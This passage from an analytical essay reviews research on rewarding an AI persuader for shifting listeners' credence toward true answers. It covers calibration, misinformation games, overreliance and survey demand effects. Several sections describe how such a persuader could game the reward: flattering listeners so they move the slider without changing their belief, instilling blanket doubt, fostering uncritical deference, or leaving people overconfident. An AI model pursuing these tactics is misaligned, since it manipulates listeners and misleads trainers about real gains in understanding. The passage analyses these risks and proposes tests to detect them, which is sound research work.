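Results from Jones and colleagues show how much the choice of score can matter with real people. In their first experiment, 123 students each finished by discussing a question they had been unsure about with a model that argued against whatever answer they had given. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Since 0% confidence means a coin toss on this scale, these averages correspond to credences of about 0.60 and 0.88 in the chosen answer. If every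 student had held exactly the average credence, the linear score would have fallen only from 0.50 to 0.48, while the Brier loss would have risen from 0.26 to 0.42. The experiment shows that a conversation can make people much more confident without making them more accurate, and that a linear score would hardly reflect this. It doesn't show what a persuader aiming at the truth would do to accuracy, because the model was right only about half the time by design.

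### Whose credence the listener ends up with

A proper rule rewards the persuader for moving the listener toward the persuader's own credence, so the result depends on how good that credence is. Language models are often poorly *calibrated*, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't match how often their statements turn out true. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four answers to a question, only one of which could be right. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but the totals ranged from roughly 198% to 315% when the researchers presented the answers as the model's own.

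Training can correct some of this. If the persuader leaves listeners at 0.95 on a type of statement that is true only 70% of the time, its average Brier loss will be higher than if it left them at 0.70, so updates will move it toward 0.70. The correction applies only to the kinds of question in the training set. It also disappears if the trainer reuses the same questions until the persuader has memorised the labels, because then q is close to 0 or 1 every time.

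*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest existing system. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to write paragraphs on trivia topics, and rewarded it with the log of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer after reading. The reader's probabilities for different answers did not automatically add up to 1, so they penalized totals above or below 1. Without this penalty, the model might have earned more reward by persuading the reader that several incompatible answers were all very likely. The trained model learned to write phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". Human readers who used its paragraphs to answer questions were at least as accurate as those who used paragraphs from a version trained only to be correct, and their confidence matched their accuracy much better.

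Readers weren't surveyed before they read the text, and the researchers told them to ignore what they already knew, so they could more or less copy the stated percentages. Ordinary listeners may discount what an AI tells them, in which case a proper scoring rule can reward exaggeration. For example, if a listener moves only halfway from 0.5 to whatever the assistant claims, an assistant with a credence of 0.7 must claim 0.9 to leave the listener at 0.7. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which presenting an AI as more confident than it was improved the accuracy of the people using it. The reward depends only on where the listener ends up, so it doesn't favour an assistant that is honest about its own uncertainty.

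The persuader's credence may also rest on reasons the listener never heard. A model that has learned from the literature on photosynthesis may reasonably be 99% sure where a tree's mass comes from. The Brier rule then rewards it most for leaving the listener 99% sure too, even if the listener has heard only the story of the willow and a confident assurance.

Even a well-calibrated AI can make people worse judges of their own reliability. In Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people guessed from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, and its average confidence was also 80%. Participants' confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's and stayed closer to it in the final stage, while their accuracy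 without help remained around 64%. About three quarters of them were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward it made their calibration worse. Telling participants immediately whether each answer was right weakened the effect. No group answered all 120 questions without the AI, so practice could explain part of the change.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) studied the same problem by changing only how an AI displayed its confidence. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They practised with a network that was right 94% of the time. Some saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were usually close to 0 or 1. Others saw more cautious probabilities from the same network, or only its verdicts. When participants later worked alone, only those who had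 seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

By the end, these people were right about 74% of the time, so confidence suited to a 94% success rate was too high for them. A trainer who scored the network's probabilities with a proper scoring rule would have preferred the well-calibrated display, which did not improve people's calibration. Similarly, a truth-shift reward might give people a suitable credence in the statement they discussed but make them too sure of answers they work out themselves.

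### A habit learned on settled questions

A capable persuader trained only on settled questions will already know nearly all the answers, so q will usually be close to 0 or 1, and even a proper scoring rule will reward it for leaving almost every listener almost certain. It then gets little practice at leaving a listener 60% confident, and may sound just as sure about open questions.

No experiment seems to have tested this with a truth-shift reward, but there is evidence from models trained to answer questions themselves. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, rewarding correct answers. They told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know, but every problem had an answer, so that reply was never rewarded. Afterwards, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, declined to answer only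 1% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, so the habit of always answering had carried over from maths to a different subject.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, such as ones missing a necessary number, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same model now declined 94% of the unanswerable factual questions. A smaller model specialised in maths improved only from 16% to 35%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 88% on school-level problems and from 55% to 47% on a set of 40 competition problems. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the retrained models also began to refuse factual questions they could have answered.

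Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, though they use a scoring rule to grade a model's own stated confidence rather than to grade a listener. Training for correctness alone raised the average calibration error on six unfamiliar datasets from 0.40 to 0.46, while adding a Brier term to the reward lowered it to 0.21.

The results from Band and colleagues suggest that training a model on settled questions need not make it express certainty. Their trivia questions all had known answers, yet the model learned to express doubt, and the better calibration carried over to biomedical questions and biographies. This is probably because a small model doesn't know many of the answers. To learn caution, then, the persuader must train on questions it is unsure about, even if someone else has settled them. Such questions would be much harder to find for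 a more capable model.

### When certainty is justified

One reply is that people should be highly confident about settled facts. Botanists have no serious doubt about where a tree's mass comes from, and a persuader that left everyone at 0.6 confidence to be cautious would be misleading them. Listeners also don't have to see all the evidence. People reasonably become sure of things by looking them up in an encyclopaedia, and a good assistant could deserve the same trust, though listeners may not be able to tell whether it does.

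The reply holds when the label is reliable, the listener has adequate grounds for believing it (including grounds for trusting the source), and the listener doesn't extend that confidence to other statements. The first condition is easy to overlook. If 2% of the trainer's labels are wrong, listeners who become certain of every label will be wrong 2% of the time but will score perfectly when graded against those labels.

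The difference between 0.98 and 1 matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose a statement is false, and a listener sees evidence that is 50 times as likely if the statement is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, a listener who gave the statement a probability of 0.98 should fall to about 0.49, one who gave it 0.999 should fall only to about 0.95, and one who gave it exactly 1 cannot move at all.

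The Brier formula gives the persuader little reason to move a listener from near-certainty to complete certainty about a true statement. Raising the listener's belief from 0.98 to 1 earns 0.0004, compared with 0.02 on the linear formula. But if the training algorithm divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, it can magnify these tiny differences. A trainer could avoid this by giving no extra reward above 0.95 or so, but then the reward would no longer distinguish well-founded certainty from mere confidence.

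### Plotting confidence against accuracy

To find out whether a persuader makes people overconfident, the trainer can test it on questions that nobody could have answered during training, such as whether a bill will pass next month. Listeners report how confident they are in their answers before and after the conversation. Once the outcomes are known, the trainer groups the answers by confidence and plots each group's average confidence against the share that were right. The points lie on the diagonal if listeners are perfectly calibrated, and on the side where confidence exceeds accuracy if they are overconfident.

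Suppose that people are on average 60% confident and right 58% of the time before the conversation, and 90% confident and right 70% of the time afterwards. If everyone holds the average confidence, their mean credence in the right answer rises from about 0.52 to 0.66, a linear gain of 0.14. Their Brier loss also rises, from 0.244 to 0.250, so by that measure the conversation did slight harm. If they had stopped at 70% confidence, the loss would have been 0.21. A trainer who looked only at the linear gain would think the persuader had succeeded, but the calibration plot would show that people had become much too sure of themselves as well as more accurate.

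The test needs many questions as well as many people. If a thousand listeners discuss the same ten events, one surprising result can change the whole plot. For a group that should be right 70% of the time, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten independent questions and under 5 with a hundred.

Good calibration isn't enough, either. Band and colleagues point out that a model which gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, would have no calibration error, but its confidence levels wouldn't help readers decide which answers to trust. If half the test events happen, a persuader could get zero calibration error by leaving every listener with a probability of 0.5 for every event. The trainer should also check that listeners are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

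The test should also include questions whose right answer is "uncertain". For some of these, the correct credence is known exactly. For example, a particular radioactive atom has a 0.5 probability of decaying within one half-life. Other questions can leave out a fact the listener would need, as in the altered maths problems. In the atom example, a listener who ends up certain has an expected Brier loss 0.25 higher than one who ends up at 0.5. The expected linear score is 0.5 whatever the listener's credence, so adding questions like this to training would not discourage false certainty under a linear reward.

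Uncertain questions need to be labeled as carefully as any others. When Shi and colleagues checked a sample of their altered problems by hand, about 87% were correctly made. Rewarding doubt on a problem that still has an answer teaches the persuader to express doubt when it shouldn't. The trainer should also vary the kinds of uncertain question, since a persuader trained only on questions about atoms and coin tosses could learn to be cautious about those and remain just as sure about next month's vote.

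## Right answers without better judgement

A listener may sincerely change their mind, and be no more certain than the evidence allows, without getting better at judging what is true. They may have begun to doubt everything, which gives mostly right answers on a test where most of the statements are false. They may have taken the AI's word for it. Or they may have accepted a true statement but drawn a false conclusion from it that the survey didn't cover. In each case the persuader gets the same truth-shift reward as if the listener had understood.

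### Doubting everything

Suppose a trainer builds a test from 80 false statements, all popular misconceptions, and 20 true but surprising ones. A listener who judges 60% of each kind correctly gets 48 + 12 = 60 right. The persuader then gives them a general lesson in doubt, with stories about hoaxes and shoddy studies but nothing about the statements themselves. Afterwards the listener rejects 80% of the false statements and accepts only 40% of the true ones, getting 64 + 8 = 72 right. If the trainer counts an answer of "true" as a credence of 1 and "false" as 0, the lesson earns the persuader an average linear gain of 0.12 per statement.

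On a test with 50 true and 50 false statements, the same listener would judge 30 of each correctly before the lesson. After it, they would get 20 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones right, so the total would still be 60. On a test made up mostly of true statements, the lesson would lower the listener's score.

| True statements in the test | Score before the lesson | Score after the lesson |
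|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 48% |

Psychologists call the ability to tell true statements from false ones *discrimination*, and a general tendency to answer "true" or "false" *response bias*. To separate the two, they compare the share of true statements a person accepts (the hit rate) with the share of false statements accepted (the false alarm rate). The lesson lowered the hit rate from 60% to 40% and the false alarm rate from 40% to 20%. The difference between the two rates is 20 points both before and after the lesson, so by this measure the listener discriminates as well as before and is only more likely to say "false".

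Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, use signal detection theory to distinguish discrimination from response bias. A person finds each statement more or less plausible and answers "true" if its plausibility reaches some cut-off. Discrimination depends on how much the true and false statements overlap in plausibility. Moving the cut-off changes only the response bias. If people answer on a scale from 1 to 7, researchers can treat each point on the scale as a cut-off and plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

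When people answer only "true" or "false", there is just one cut-off, and whether their judgement appears to have improved can depend on the measure. The area under a curve drawn through the single point in the example is 0.60 both before and after the lesson. Another common measure, d′, assumes that plausibility follows two bell curves of equal width and gives the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It rises from 0.51 to 0.59, so a researcher who used it might report a small improvement.

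A persuader that can identify the right answers can get more reward by arguing for each of them than by casting doubt on everything. Blanket doubt helps when the persuader can't tell which statements are true, or when the trainer scores the listener on many statements after one conversation. If doubt lowers credence in every statement by 0.10, the average linear gain is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06 on the list of misconceptions, where 80% of the statements are false, and zero on a balanced list. Most statements on a list taken mainly from textbooks would be true, so the persuader would gain by making people more credulous.

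### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

Researchers have long argued about this problem in the case of Bad News, a free browser game that over a million people have played. The player spreads misinformation and wins followers with six techniques, such as impersonating people and trolling. The designers compare the game to a vaccine because its weakened dose of misinformation is meant to prepare players for the real thing. *Good News about Bad News* (2020) reported that the game changed people's ratings of how reliable posts were by 0.60 standard deviations, a sizeable effect for research of this kind.

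Most such studies compared average ratings, which mix discrimination with response bias. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used ROC curves to reanalyse five of them, covering Bad News and a similar game called Go Viral!. Where the true and false items were comparable, neither game improved discrimination, but players became more inclined to rate all news as false. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report in *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) that, in the 2020 study, players' discrimination changed by 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and their response bias by 0.47.

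Two of the Bad News experiments did show better discrimination. In one, with about 14,000 players, the researchers had invented the false headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported and people already rated them close to the top of the scale. Doubt could therefore lower ratings of the false headlines more than ratings of the true ones. The other, with 1,002 people in India, found a fairly large improvement of 0.45. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may simply have been easier.

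Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the Indian experiment with 150 people of Indian nationality and gave about half of them the two sets in the opposite order. Discrimination didn't change (an effect of 0.04), and the data were about ten times as likely if the game had no effect as under the alternative they tested. Response bias didn't change detectably either, so this experiment doesn't support the claim that the game makes people cynical. Each test used only two true headlines, so it only roughly measures how each person treats true news.

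Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), who include two leading researchers behind Bad News, give a partial answer in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. They accept that such games may affect how people judge real news, and they add feedback exercises to address this. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' figures for an experiment with 2,558 people, the game with exercises improved discrimination by 0.06, while the game alone left it unchanged. Both versions made people more doubtful, but the shift was smaller with the exercises (0.16 against 0.35). In another of the experiments, which had no control group, discrimination improved by 0.19.

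Feedback doesn't guarantee better judgement, though. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, gave people feedback as they practised telling true headlines from false ones, and compared them with people who played Bad News or did nothing. The groups showed no detectable difference in discrimination.

Another defence is that the games teach people to recognise manipulation, which isn't quite the same as falsehood. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* explains that researchers chose each misleading test post for the manipulation technique it used, and that some of the posts may be partly true. A player who distrusts a manipulative but accurate post has arguably learned what the game taught. But this doesn't explain why players also came to distrust ordinary news, which the researchers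 included because it used none of the techniques. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review of such games, notes that the dispute isn't over. The better-controlled results suggest that any gain in discrimination is small.

How much blanket doubt matters depends on what people go on to read. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that most people come across more true news than false, which puts them nearer the bottom row of the table than the top. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that rejecting a truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood. Someone who wrongly doubts that vaccines work may refuse one, which will usually do more damage than wrongly believing that phone masts cause COVID-19.

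### Taking the AI's word for it

A listener can also reach the right answer by adopting whatever the AI tells them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use *overreliance* to mean relying on a language model beyond what its abilities justify. They distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. On a test where the AI is always right, overreliance produces perfect scores.

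In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people's answers on questions the AI model GPT-5-mini got right with their answers on questions it got wrong. They picked questions on which the model was least confident and showed 46 people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Other people answered the same questions without its suggestions. The results cover 122 questions.

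Seeing the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% where the AI's own answer was right, a gain of 17.4 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 29.0). Where it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a gain of 5.3 points that could be due to chance (−2.2 to 12.7). People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

A survey limited to questions the AI got right would have shown only the gain of 17.4 points. The two gains differ by 12.1 points, but the published intervals imply a standard error of roughly 7 points for that difference, so the contrast is less certain than it looks. On average, the suggestions did not make people do worse where the AI was wrong, perhaps because its second answer was sometimes correct. Some of the help also went beyond giving people answers to copy. On questions about long texts, a suggestion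 could direct people to a passage they had missed, which they could then check themselves.

In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant has built up a record. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, every assistant argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of (95% confident on average). The success rates given earlier for students without feedback (48% for consistently wrong assistants and 38% for consistently right ones) come from this fifth conversation, so they measure how often students gave up a correct answer.

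Other students learned after each conversation whether their answer was right, so they could see the assistant's record. An assistant that had been wrong four times talked 21% of them out of a correct answer, while one that had been right four times talked 67% of them out of one. Truth-shift training should produce an assistant with a very good record on settled questions, and people who see that record may be especially likely to follow the assistant when it is wrong.

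Students deferred even more when they were unsure of their answers. In an experiment without feedback, always-wrong assistants persuaded 89% of these students in the last conversation, and always-right assistants persuaded 90%. In a similar experiment with feedback, assistants that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61%. Those students afterwards rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so many had followed advice from an assistant they considered unreliable.

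Conversation gave the truth some advantage, but mostly among people who were already confident. Across the experiments, when people were 50% confident in their answer, an assistant arguing for the truth succeeded about 1 percentage point more often than one arguing for a falsehood. When they were 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points. People usually ask an AI a question because they aren't sure of the answer. The studies with and without feedback mostly involved students at one university, who earned nothing for being right. People might check advice more carefully if they had something to lose by being wrong.

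### When relying on the AI is reasonable

It can be reasonable to believe a source that is usually right, such as an encyclopaedia. Across all the questions Xu and colleagues scored, the AI was right on 68.9%, while the majority answer of a few people working without it was right on 49.9%. Someone who copied the AI every time would have done much better than someone who worked everything out themselves.

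Deferring can even be sensible for a person who would do slightly better alone. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who gains γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and pays an effort cost λ for working the answer out. If P_AI is the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right alone, the person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

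P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

With γ and β both 1 and λ at 0.1, someone who would be right 80% of the time on their own should accept the answer of an AI that is right 76% of the time. Accepting is worth 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52 on average, and working out the answer is worth 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.50. Effort matters more when the stakes are lower, and a listener in an unpaid survey has almost nothing at stake.

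Holstein and colleagues then had 180 people classify distorted images with an AI's help. When they paid a bonus for correct independent work on images where the AI was unsure, people over-relied on the AI less and made better final decisions. A flat bonus on every image led some people to pursue the bonus in ways that made them less accurate. Deference in a survey may therefore partly reflect what participants are paid for, and the same listeners might think harder about a decision of their own.

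But relying on a source is reasonable only if you would rely on it less when it became unreliable. The students who received no feedback mostly didn't adjust this way, although they had some sense of the assistant's quality. In the experiment with unsure students, they followed the wrong assistants as readily as the right ones, yet rated the wrong ones as mistaken more often in a survey afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues contrast language models with calculators. Losing some speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are almost never wrong and the skill is narrow, but language models still make mistakes across the many kinds of thinking that people hand over to them.

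Deference therefore counts as reward gaming only if the developer wanted people to judge better, or presents the gain as evidence that they do.

### The belief next to the one that was scored

Suppose the persuader tells a listener that a tree is made "out of thin air". The listener's credence that most of a tree's dry mass comes from the air rises from 0.40 to 0.90, which is closer to the truth. But the listener also concludes that the soil does little except hold the tree up. If the survey had asked whether an apple tree would grow almost as well in soil with no nitrogen, their credence would have risen from 0.20 to 0.60, because they would wrongly assume that the tree could get its nitrogen from the air, which is mostly nitrogen.

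That conclusion is false. An apple tree can't use nitrogen gas directly and takes the nitrogen it needs through its roots. The scored statement is true because this nitrogen weighs very little compared with the wood, but the tree can't grow properly without it. A gardener who believed the scored statement and the false conclusion might stop feeding the tree.

Under the linear formula, the persuader earns 0.50 for the scored belief and would have lost 0.40 if the unscored belief had counted. Under the Brier formula, it earns 0.35 and would have lost 0.32. One more unscored false conclusion of similar size would make the conversation harmful on balance by either measure, but the reward would not change.

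Training can encourage the false conclusion even if the persuader doesn't know about it. A striking phrase may move the slider further than an accurate account of what comes from the air, the water and the soil. Mentioning nitrogen would protect the listener from the mistake, but it would use up a message and might make the main statement sound less certain. If conversations that leave nitrogen out score slightly higher on average, the training update makes them more common.

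Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe a similar case in public education about mental illness. Campaigns that emphasised biological causes helped people see that mental illness isn't a choice, so they blamed patients less. But the campaigns also encouraged a belief that mental illness is hard-wired and can't be treated, which could make employers less willing to hire patients and landlords less willing to rent to them. A survey that measured only blame would have made the campaigns look successful.

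### Tests of judgement

To detect blanket doubt, the trainer should use equal numbers of true and false statements and report the hit rate and false alarm rate separately. The two kinds of statement also have to be equally familiar and equally surprising. Otherwise a listener can score well with a rule such as "reject anything that sounds odd". If the second survey uses different statements from the first, half the listeners should get the two sets in the opposite order, as in the repeat of the Indian experiment. To predict how people will do outside the test, the trainer can reweight the two rates by how often people meet true and false claims there.

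The trainer can ask listeners new questions, to be answered without the AI, to test whether they can use what they learned, which psychologists call *transfer*. Someone who understands where a tree's mass comes from should be able to work out that most of a burning log goes into the air, and might even work out that a person who loses fat breathes most of it out as carbon dioxide. The trainer also needs a comparison group that has seen the right answer without any explanation. Jones and colleagues used such hints, though for a different purpose. If people who talked with the persuader do no better on the log question than people who read "the correct answer is: true", the conversation taught them little beyond the answer.

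Deference is hard to see while the AI is nearly always right. Imagine two listeners who each accept 90% of the AI's correct verdicts on whether statements are true. One also accepts 90% of its wrong verdicts, and the other only 40%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they judge 86% and 88.5% of the statements correctly, a difference an ordinary test could easily miss. If the AI is wrong on half the test, they judge 50% and 75% correctly.

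The trainer therefore has to include conversations in which an assistant argues for the wrong answer, and tell all participants the right answer afterwards. A separate model can argue for the wrong answers, so that the persuader never practises misleading people. Participants need to know in advance that some advice may be wrong, but this warning can make them doubt all advice. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading information lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. The useful measure is therefore how much more often people accept right advice than wrong advice. In the complementarity study, people who saw two suggested answers accepted right advice 77% of the time and wrong advice 61% of the time, a difference of 16 points.

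Asking about reasons can reveal that a listener who gave a true answer has also drawn a false conclusion. The trainer might ask the listener to explain the answer, to say what evidence would change their mind, or to predict what happens to the apple tree without nitrogen. A listener can repeat the persuader's explanation without understanding it, so a prediction about a case the persuader never mentioned is usually more informative than a summary. A poor explanation is weaker evidence of what the listener understands, since people often understand more than they can put into words. Somebody also has to think of the related questions beforehand, and a subject expert will foresee only some of the mistakes a listener might make. Asking a few listeners to explain at length what they now believe is a good way to find the other mistakes.

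## Changing the survey answer instead of the belief

In the cases so far, the listener believed the answer they gave on the second survey, even when they had poor reasons for it. But a listener can also move the slider after a conversation that hardly changed their belief, and the persuader earns the same reward.

Suppose a persuader has two ways of talking about trees. In style A, it explains how leaves take in carbon dioxide and what happens to the carbon. In style B, it explains less and spends more of its time thanking the listener, praising their questions and saying it hopes the conversation has been useful.

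| Style | Change in belief | Added out of politeness | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points | 3 points | 8 points |
| B | 2 points | 7 points | 9 points |

If the trainer compares two conversations in each style with the same listener, the average gain is 8.5. Style A is half a point below that average and style B is half a point above it, so the update makes style B more likely. If the persuader switches completely to style B, the average reward rises by one point, but the average change in belief falls from 5 points to 2. Some algorithms also divide by the standard deviation, which would double the half-point differences to −1 and +1.

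### Why people move the slider

A demand effect occurs when people change their survey answers to match what they think the researchers want. In an ordinary survey they have to guess what that is, but here most listeners can probably tell, because an AI has just spent ten minutes arguing that wood comes from the air and then the question about wood appears again. The AI could remove any doubt by mentioning that most people change their answer after a talk like this one.

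Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with any statement one is given. If it stays constant, it raises both survey answers equally and cancels out when the trainer subtracts one from the other. The persuader gains only by strengthening it, perhaps by asking a run of questions that anyone would answer "yes" to, such as whether trees need light and whether leaves are green. This works only for statements labeled "true", because agreement with a statement labeled "false" lowers the persuader's reward.

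People are also polite to machines. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reviews research in which people applied social rules to computers even when they knew they were dealing with one. If the persuader ends by saying that it enjoyed the conversation and hopes its explanation was clear, someone may feel rude leaving the slider at 40 and move it without having changed their belief.

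Other listeners just want to finish. A persuader could keep returning to the subject while a listener disagrees, and offer to move on to the last question as soon as the listener says that something makes sense. (It could also learn to demand a changed answer outright, which would be coercion.) Wardle and her co-authors studied transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and quote participants who plainly wanted to leave. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." These participants said they weren't convinced, which suggests that impatience doesn't always produce agreement. Someone who cares less about where trees get their mass might give in more easily.

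Finally, people like to look open-minded. If a persuader remarks that only an unusually fair person changes their answer after hearing new evidence, a listener who doesn't move the slider may feel stubborn. But some people want to look consistent and will under-report a real change. An honest persuader would lose reward with these listeners, while one that praised flexibility would get it back.

None of these remarks has to be false, and most would seem polite. A trainer reading the style B transcripts would find a friendly assistant that gave rather thin explanations.

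### How far people go to please a researcher

Economists have measured the wish to please by telling people what the researcher wants. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this with 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or deciding how much to invest in something risky. Their seven online experiments included about 19,000 people, mostly from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They told some participants that they expected people to give, invest or work more than usual, and told others that they expected less. If these statements are stronger than any hint in the ordinary instructions, what people would do on average with no hint lies between the averages of the two groups.

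With this mild wording, the two averages were only 0.13 standard deviations apart, and in most tasks the difference could have been due to chance. When de Quidt and colleagues used a stronger wording, which began "You will do us a favor if you", the averages were 0.6 standard deviations apart.

We can compare these figures with the slider using the survey from the earlier example of regression to the mean, where answers had a standard deviation of about 22 points.

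| Wording | Average distance | Range across tasks | Average on the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We expect" | 0.13 SD | about 0 to 0.29 SD | 3 points |
| "Do us a favor" | 0.6 SD | 0.23 to 1.06 SD | 13 points |

The conversion is a rough guide, because the tasks measured choices about money and effort rather than factual beliefs. It suggests that a mild hint shifts answers by a point or two in either direction, and a direct request by perhaps six or seven. In a task where participants earned money by working, the researchers estimated that participants valued pleasing them as much as a 20% rise in the rate of pay.

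Political scientists have found even less. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments in five surveys with more than 12,000 people. One tested whether people choose a news story because of the outlet that offers it, and another whether Americans are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. Before each experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen participants what result they expected. If people wanted to help, the experiment's effect should have been larger among those who were told, but on average it was the same as among those who weren't.

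The researchers also told some participants that they expected readers to pick news from outlets critical of their own party, since people often say they want to hear diverse views. This appeal to open-mindedness didn't make participants any more likely to pick such outlets.

Then they offered a bonus of 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, the effect of describing a country as a democracy grew by 14 percentage points, and the effect in a welfare experiment grew by 5, a borderline result. Among participants from Qualtrics, a survey company with a less practised pool, the bonus made no detectable difference. Some people can therefore shift their answers on purpose, but they usually don't.

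*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing an adversary. It tests whether a dishonest researcher could reverse a known result by making opposite requests in the two halves of an experiment. People usually pay too much for a lottery ticket with a small chance of winning and too little for one with a large chance. Students asked to offer less still offered $1.74 on average for a one-in-ten chance of $10, which is worth $1 on average. Students asked to offer more offered only $6.11 for a nine-in-ten chance, worth $9. This pattern and the other expected effects tested persisted among students and in two online groups. But in the larger online samples, the requests created an apparent effect where there should have been none.

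The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects and that their impact is likely limited. That seems right for a fixed questionnaire. If a trainer tested an ordinary chatbot not trained on survey answers, respondents' politeness would probably account for only a small part of an 8-point gain.

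### When training searches for the wording

Training favours whichever conversations report the highest gains, so the result depends on how much politeness *varies* between styles rather than on its average.

Suppose that across a persuader's possible styles, the change in belief has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the amount politeness adds to the survey answer has a standard deviation of 3. If the two are independent and normally distributed, reported gains have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 points. Among 100 randomly chosen styles, the highest reported gain will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 9 points, above that of a typical style. Politeness contributes 9/13 of the variance, so on average it accounts for about 6.3 of those points, and the change in belief accounts for about 2.8.

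The average amount of politeness doesn't appear in this calculation. Even if it were zero, with half the styles making people a little more agreeable and the other half a little more contrary, most of the best style's advantage would still come from politeness. The experiments above measured the response to a few sentences, so they provide little evidence about the variation between thousands of ways of conducting a conversation. But they show that wording matters, because de Quidt and colleagues more than quadrupled the response by changing "we expect" to "do us a favor".

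Small differences also matter more in training than in most research. An economist studying whether people overvalue unlikely prizes can ignore a two-point distortion if the effect is much larger. A training algorithm, however, ranks conversations against each other, and in the example the reported gains of styles A and B differ by only one point. If survey noise has a standard deviation of 10 points per answer, as in the earlier example, that difference would reach two standard errors with about 1,600 conversations in each style. A large training run could easily include that many. Larger samples likewise allowed Winichakul and colleagues to produce false effects.

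Conversation also removes some of the protection against demand effects that online surveys have. Mummolo and Peterson point out that these effects in laboratories came mainly from hints researchers gave in person, and an automated survey has no researcher present. Their participants also saw only one version of each experiment, so they had to work out what the other version was before they could give the answer the researchers wanted. A persuader can give hints, and a listener who answers the same question before and after an argument can easily tell which answer is wanted. An influential earlier paper found that asking the same question twice did not distort results and recommended the practice. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* cautions that this conclusion rests on just six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced respondents.

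Some of the small effects may reflect inattention, an objection that *Hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) raises against Mummolo and Peterson's result. Mummolo and Peterson's data give the objection some support. About a third of people who received no information could pick the right hypothesis from a list afterwards, and telling people the hypothesis raised that share by only 19 percentage points in the news experiment. If learning the hypothesis had moved each newly informed person's answer by 10 points, the average would have moved by less than 2. By contrast, listeners who have exchanged messages with an AI for ten minutes have probably noticed what it was arguing for.

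All of this is inferred from experiments on other questions. No study seems to have trained a persuader on a truth-shift reward and then measured how much of the gain came from politeness. Charm may stop having any further effect past some point, and heavy flattery may make listeners suspicious. In Winichakul and colleagues' experiments, even a direct request for a favour moved most answers very little. Good explanations may also vary more in their effect than pleasant remarks do, in which case training would mostly find better explanations. Swapping the two standard deviations in the calculation above, so that belief varies by 3 points and politeness by 2, reverses the result.

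### What people do afterwards

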